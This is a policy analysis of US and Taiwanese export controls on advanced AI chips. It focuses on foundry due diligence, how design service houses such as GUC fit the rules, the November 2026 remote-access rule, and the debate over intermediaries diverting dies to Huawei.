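The foundry handles most of the paperwork that comes with authorised status. Every quarter TSMC must send BIS the name, address and contact details of each authorised designer for which it makes chips that are, or that BIS presumes to be, covered by 3A090.a. It must also report the product names, any model numbers it knows and the quantities sold. The first reports were due by 31 May 2025. Once BIS approves a designer, the foundry can stop reporting on it.

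Each report includes a customer-vetting form. The questions cover the designer's legitimacy as a business, whether it or anyone else in the transaction appears on a US government screening list, and whether the order has suspicious features, such as a freight forwarder as the final destination or a buyer who is paying too much. An answer of "yes" is a red flag that TSMC has to resolve before going ahead.

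These are reasonable questions, and a foundry that had asked them about an unfamiliar customer would have had a better chance of noticing a front company. But they are only useful if TSMC asks them about the right company. GUC would presumably pass easily, given its long ties to TSMC. If the form describes GUC, BIS may learn very little about the client that owns the chip. BIS's willingness to enforce the rule is also in doubt. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that a House member was still calling on the government to enforce it.

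### Who is the designer when GUC places the order?

The 2025 rule depends heavily on who the "IC designer" is, but the five definitions BIS added don't include that term. A company like Nvidia is clearly the designer of its chips, but the designer is less obvious on a GUC turnkey job, because the client owns the design while GUC may have done most of the engineering.

Some of BIS's wording would fit GUC. BIS described approved designers as companies likely to classify accurately "the items they request advanced foundries to fabricate", and on a turnkey job GUC makes the request. BIS also wrote that companies can't vouch for the performance of chips they haven't designed, packaged or tested, and GUC's engineers may know the chip better than the client does.

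The rule's purpose suggests that the designer is the client rather than the design house. BIS wrote the rule to stop Chinese buyers, who were using intermediaries and shell companies, from placing orders through firms that might misstate a chip's specifications. If a Taiwanese design house counted as the designer of every chip it laid out, a Chinese client could benefit from the design house's status just by hiring it, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended. The safer reading is that the company that owns the design is the designer, but the 2025 text doesn't settle the question, and BIS doesn't appear to have published guidance that does.

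Whether GUC or its client counts as the designer also matters for GUC's other clients. If the client is the designer and is on the approved list, the client's approval applies and GUC's own status is irrelevant. If GUC is the designer, it has to seek approval before its authorised status runs out. Otherwise it must rely on the transistor count, which does not help with a large AI accelerator. BIS's presumption about such a chip is correct, although GUC could still supply it without a licence to an American or European customer in most places.

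### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced another rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power in data centres abroad. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American-owned companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and leaves fewer ways to lift the foundry presumption.

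Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the last change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. If either is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in one of the five newly added countries, neither the foundry nor an approved packaging company can now lift the presumption by attesting to the transistor count, which leaves only the route for approved and authorised designers, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*).

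A Chinese-owned designer must apply for a licence because it can't get either status. An independent designer in Singapore can seek approval under the 2025 criteria. 이 reported that small chip designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count routes, and that BIS wanted to stop Chinese firms from setting up companies in South-East Asia and splitting AI chips into pieces small enough to pass. The 2025 rule adds up all the dies in one package, but not separate packages that a buyer later connects on a circuit board.

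The data-centre part of the rule may affect GUC directly, because GUC sells and delivers finished chips. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. GUC would therefore have to consider its customer's customers as well as its customer, at least when the chip is an AI accelerator.

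TSMC responded within days. DIGITIMES's *美國商務部禁令生效 台積電、三星同步暫停對中客戶出貨部分晶片* (2026) reported that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers they would pause shipments of some processors while seeking US licences. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cited two people familiar with TSMC's new guidance who said the company was halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a licence. Chinese designers could generally still use the 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips had no HBM and needed no advanced packaging.

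The guidance also requires closer checks on a customer's location, parent company, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. According to The Straits Times, these checks extend to orders placed through intermediaries, including those in Taiwan. GUC's turnkey business fits that description, although the report didn't name GUC or any other design house. If TSMC applies the guidance as described, it will check the chip's owner and not just GUC, however the rule defines "designer".

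TSMC hasn't confirmed the details. It told Reuters that it would comply with the new regulations as applicable and that it doesn't comment on market rumours. GUC doesn't appear to have commented on the rule. There is no public indication that GUC is on the Entity List, so its orders for non-Chinese clients can continue. Its advanced work for Chinese clients now depends on US licences.

### One order under three sets of rules

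Suppose a Chinese company owns the design of a 7-nanometre chip with 20 billion transistors and no HBM. It hires a Taiwanese design house, which orders the wafers from TSMC in its own name and has TSMC package the chips in Taiwan. Nobody involved is on the Entity List, and the Chinese company says the chip's performance is below the US threshold.

| Rules | How they apply to the chip | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
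| October 2023 | Red Flag 19 doesn't apply | TSMC can make it without a licence if it has no other reason to doubt the client |
| January 2025 | BIS presumes an AI chip, but TSMC can attest to fewer than 30 billion transistors | TSMC can make it without a licence |
| November 2026 | BIS presumes an AI chip, and the attestation no longer counts for a Chinese-owned design | TSMC needs a licence |

In 2023, the controls depended on the client reporting a chip's performance honestly. The design house passed the figure on to TSMC, which had no specific duty to test it. If the figure was false, the chip had needed a licence all along, but this might be discovered only if someone took a finished product apart.

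Under the November 2024 letter, the outcome of the second case depends on the type of chip. If it is an AI accelerator, TSMC's halt would have covered it despite its modest size. If it is a networking chip, the order could go ahead under the January 2025 rule, and TSMC's control of the packaging would make it hard for the client to lie about the transistor count. The client could lose this route by sending the bare dies to an unapproved packaging company. However, some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until November 2026, according to a source cited in The Straits Times, though Reuters couldn't verify the arrangements.

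Under the November 2026 rule, the Chinese company could try to argue that the Taiwanese design house is the real designer and has authorised status, but TSMC's reported guidance makes that argument unlikely to succeed. The Chinese company could redesign the chip for the 28-nanometre process, which would normally take it outside the presumption, but the chip would be larger, slower or use more power. If an American company owned the same 20-billion-transistor chip, TSMC could still lift the presumption by attesting to its transistor count.

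## Whether intermediaries remain a gap in the controls

The November 2026 rule most tightly restricts chip designers that are openly Chinese or have a base or parent in one of the five newly added countries. The next company to order dies for Huawei may not fit either description. If it registers in Taiwan or Japan and hides its owner, the foundry has to discover the owner itself, possibly through a design service house.

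### Lawmakers and analysts who want foundries to look harder

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for a worldwide licence requirement, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In a letter to BIS of 6 August 2026, John Moolenaar, writing for the House Select Committee on China, warned that a foundry might as a result think it could send unpackaged advanced dies to an unapproved designer outside China without doing the required due diligence checks.

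Elizabeth Warren had put it more strongly in a July letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, writing that the administration had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the requirement that made it effective. BIS issued guidance on 31 May and 17 June 2026 about sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but neither document dealt with foundries. Warren pointed out that BIS first uploaded the June document under a filename beginning "fdd-faqs" and later renamed it. FDD is the usual abbreviation for foundry due diligence. The filename is weak evidence that BIS dropped a planned clarification, but Warren also cited a Politico story from that month headlined "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers".

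Central News Agency's *US Senators Urge Stricter Rules on TSMC and Other Foundries* (2026) describes a June letter from a Republican and a Democrat who wanted to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, made a similar complaint about the May guidance, noting that it set no due diligence duties for chip producers and let firms that had bought controlled equipment without a licence keep running it.

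Nobody has shown that a foundry exploited the doubt about the rule. Moolenaar himself wrote that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) was also still treating the rule as in force in April 2026, when it extended one of the rule's deadlines. Moolenaar asked the bureau to brief the committee by the end of August on any diversion it had found, but no answer appears to be public.

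Moolenaar suggested that BIS either issue guidance confirming that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries, or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a new worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies. BIS repealed the rule in November, but the licence requirements that Morrison Foerster describes cover listed groups of countries plus the five additions, which is narrower than he wanted. On that reading, a foundry can presume that a die is a powerful AI chip and still need no licence to sell it to an apparently independent company in Taiwan or Japan, so the effectiveness of the controls depends on whether the company really is independent.

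In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the former TSMC lawyer Fang-Wei Lin and Barath Harithas wrote that Chinese firms had exploited "shell companies and intermediary design firms", and judged that the two January 2025 rules together closed most of the loopholes. That judgment needs revising because BIS never enforced one of the two rules. They also doubted that BIS had the staff and systems to track chips after sale, because exporters generally can't see whether a customer passes them on.

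Lin and Harithas call export controls "speed bumps" that buy the United States time. By that standard a small leak is tolerable, but the leak to Huawei was large, at two million dies or more.

### What the chip industry objects to

The US chip industry accepts that some controls are necessary. But in comments sent to BIS in March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained that the foundry rule covers chips that pose no danger and requires assurances that nobody can honestly give.

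Packaging is the best example. If a designer is neither approved nor authorised and an outside company will do the packaging, the foundry needs that company's attestation about the finished chip before shipping the wafers. The chip is not finished at that stage, so the packaging company can only attest to a plan, using technical details from the foundry. This matters because BIS wanted the attestation to replace a customer's word with a fact that somebody had checked.

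The association also asked BIS to exempt multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. Each design usually yields a few hundred dies. As a fallback, the association proposed a cap of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per run for each end user. At 600 dies a run, Huawei would have needed more than 3,300 runs to collect two million dies, so a capped exemption looks like a safe concession. It would also help design service houses, since prototypes are part of what they sell.

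A proposed exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors is riskier. At the density of TSMC's original 7-nanometre process, 10 billion transistors occupy about 110 square millimetres, and six dies of that size would match the transistor count of the die in Huawei's chip. The association anticipated the problem and offered to exclude chips with HBM or an equivalent capability, such as a die-to-die connection, from the exemption. But applying that exclusion requires someone to examine the chip's design, and BIS chose transistor counts partly to avoid that.

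The association also asked BIS to leave "dummy" transistors out of the 30-billion limit. These do no computing and keep the chip's surface even during manufacturing. Excluding them makes sense as engineering, but it would let a dishonest designer describe working circuitry as dummy transistors. BIS's area-based count is cruder but harder to cheat.

The association warned that foreign customers were turning to suppliers outside US jurisdiction and that American technology risked being "designed out" of their products. The worry is reasonable, since about 70% of the US industry's revenue comes from overseas customers. But the foundry rule had been in effect for only six weeks, so there was little to measure.

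Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan's Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls*, from the same month, found that alignment with Washington hadn't imposed major financial costs on Taiwanese firms, whose exports to China had grown since the first controls. TSMC had more orders than it could fill. A design service house with a few large Chinese clients has less protection if it loses one, as Alchip found when it lost Phytium.

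The industry's strongest argument concerns legal certainty. The association asked BIS to publish answers to technical questions quickly. More than a year later, Moolenaar was still asking BIS whether the rule's licence requirement applied. The November 2026 rule then took effect on the day BIS published it, with comments open until 19 January 2027. The press release for that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), discussed data centres but didn't mention foundries.

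### Does losing TSMC speed up China's own factories?

Another objection is that a Chinese company that can use TSMC has little reason to use a worse factory at home, so cutting it off gives SMIC customers, money and practice. TechInsights, the laboratory that found the TSMC die in Huawei's chip, made this argument briefly in *Taiwan's Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC* (2025), saying that Taiwan's restrictions on the two companies might accelerate China's development of its own tools and materials. It also expected the restrictions to reinforce the lead of Taiwanese, South Korean and American companies in the most advanced chips, so it wasn't arguing that the controls would backfire overall.

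Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who helped to develop US technology controls in government, thinks factory equipment is the constraint on China's chipmaking. In *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), he told a House subcommittee that China still couldn't make logic chips more advanced than 7 nanometres at scale. A factory with only Chinese tools could probably manage 90 nanometres, a process that dates from 2004. China's best factories were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by late 2025.

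McGuire did expect China's output of 7-nanometre AI chips to grow. China bought 90 immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

The timing of those purchases counts against the argument that access to TSMC makes China complacent. According to Moolenaar, Huawei was getting TSMC dies through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024, so China was stocking up on machines while the dies were still arriving. This isn't conclusive, because the US controls of October 2022 had already given Chinese companies good reason to prepare for tighter ones. But it suggests that closing the Sophgo route added little to a drive that was well under way.

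There appears to be no reliable public figure for how many AI dies SMIC made in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026, so Huawei's sales late in the year would be a useful substitute. If sales held up without those dies, SMIC must have expanded a great deal or Huawei must have found another supplier. For now, the best-supported view is that losing TSMC increases demand for SMIC's chips, while the supply of foreign machines limits how many SMIC can make.

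### What a foundry can tell from a design

A transistor count is evidence of what a chip can do, not of how someone will use it. By BIS's method, the die in Huawei's chip has about twice the permitted number of transistors, so an order like Sophgo's would now stand out whatever the customer wrote on a form. The logic die in Huawei's Ascend 950 is smaller, at about 400 square millimetres. At TSMC's 7-nanometre density, it would have roughly 36 billion transistors, still over the limit but not by much.

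If a customer orders smaller dies and has another company join them, the foundry still relies on that company's transistor count. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that a company that only tests chips can't verify the count.

CSIS pointed out that a foundry may also be unable to export a harmless 16-nanometre chip simply because no acceptable party will attest to its performance. A foundry can identify chips that deserve questions, but it cannot tell from the layout or the count whether the buyer is a front for Huawei.

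### Does a design service house add a check or hide the owner?

A design service house is well placed to know what a chip is. A client could misstate the chip's performance on TSMC's forms, but would have a much harder time misleading the people laying out the circuits. The check is weaker if the client's own engineers write the logic and GUC only turns it into a layout.

Finding out who owns a client takes different skills from designing chips. A design service house sees much the same company records as a foundry would, and it earns nothing from a job it turns down. TSMC's reported guidance of November 2026 suggests that it no longer wants to rely on an intermediary's word about ownership.

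"Intermediary design firms" in the CSIS analysis could describe design service houses, but Lin and Harithas gave no example of one hiding a client, and neither the Sophgo case nor Alchip's work for Phytium is such an example. There also seems to be no public case of a design service house identifying a front company and turning it away, so there is little direct evidence for either view.

BIS may have better evidence. In her July letter, Warren asked for every quarterly report that foundries had submitted under the 2025 rule since May 2025, along with the customer-vetting forms. Those forms would show whether foundries list the design service house or its client.

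### Who should carry the penalty?

Moolenaar and Warren both concentrate on foundries for practical reasons. A front company can close down, and its owners may be in China. TSMC needs American tools and customers, so it can't ignore a fine. The threat of a large fine also gives it a reason to question design service houses more persistently than BIS could.

The drawback is that a foundry may be held responsible for a lie told by its customer's customer. CSIS noted that the 2025 rule already placed the heaviest compliance burden on foundries.

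The rule's presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, and GUC is probably neither. GUC needs a licence to export finished chips if they are in fact controlled and the destination or buyer requires one, but it doesn't have to start by presuming that the chips are controlled. A design service house deceived by its client would therefore have a better defence than TSMC.

This gives the company closest to the client the lighter duty. It would make more sense to hold the foundry responsible for what it can see, such as die and order sizes, and the design service house responsible for identifying the client and passing the name on. The data-centre part of the November 2026 rule comes closer to this. As Morrison Foerster explain, it covers later re-exports and transfers within a country, even by someone who had no part in the original sale, so a design service house couldn't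 leave compliance to TSMC.

### Taiwan's own controls

US export controls constrain TSMC much more than they constrain a trader in Taiwan who forges shipping papers. US officials can't arrest anyone there, so they rely on Taiwanese prosecutors, who can bring charges only under Taiwanese law.

In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export blacklist, which bars Taiwanese firms from doing business with them without government permission. This alone would not have stopped Sophgo's orders, because they were in Sophgo's name. The list may also have older gaps. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese researcher advised examining companies that Washington listed before 2022, without copying every US decision. These companies include Phytium, which BIS listed in 2021.

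*Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Taipei Times, reports that sending AI chips to China without permission still wasn't a crime in Taiwan a year after the Huawei listing. When prosecutors made their first known detentions of suspected chip smugglers the month before the story, they had to rely on charges of falsifying documents. Officials were considering controls on sales to all customers in China, probably for AI chips above a performance threshold. Unlike a blacklist, these controls would still apply to a front company in China that used a new name, though a front company in a third country might escape them.

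The plan became more specific in October. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reported that Taiwan would add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, under the Foreign Trade Act. The fine is trivial compared with the value of a shipment, so prison would be the main deterrent. In November, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the economy ministry planned to align local rules with the US foreign direct product rule.

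These wider controls were not yet in force in early December 2026. On 6 December, the ministry said it was still studying the plans and discussing them with companies (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*).

Taiwan can prosecute some cases without them. In August prosecutors charged nine people, including employees of Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro, with using false paperwork to send 74 servers to China through Japan and Indonesia. Customs officers seized another 56 servers before they were shipped. With the usual eight processors each, the 74 servers would have held about 600 Nvidia B300 chips. Each chip is several times as powerful as Huawei's 910B, but the Sophgo orders still involved far more computing power.

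The proposed controls would cover chips as well as servers. They might also cover bare dies, depending on how the ministry defines a chip, but it doesn't seem to have published the text of the controls. They seem less likely to cover design services, because the public descriptions mention only goods. A Taiwanese design services company that shipped finished AI chips to China would probably need permission, but one that sold only the design work might not.
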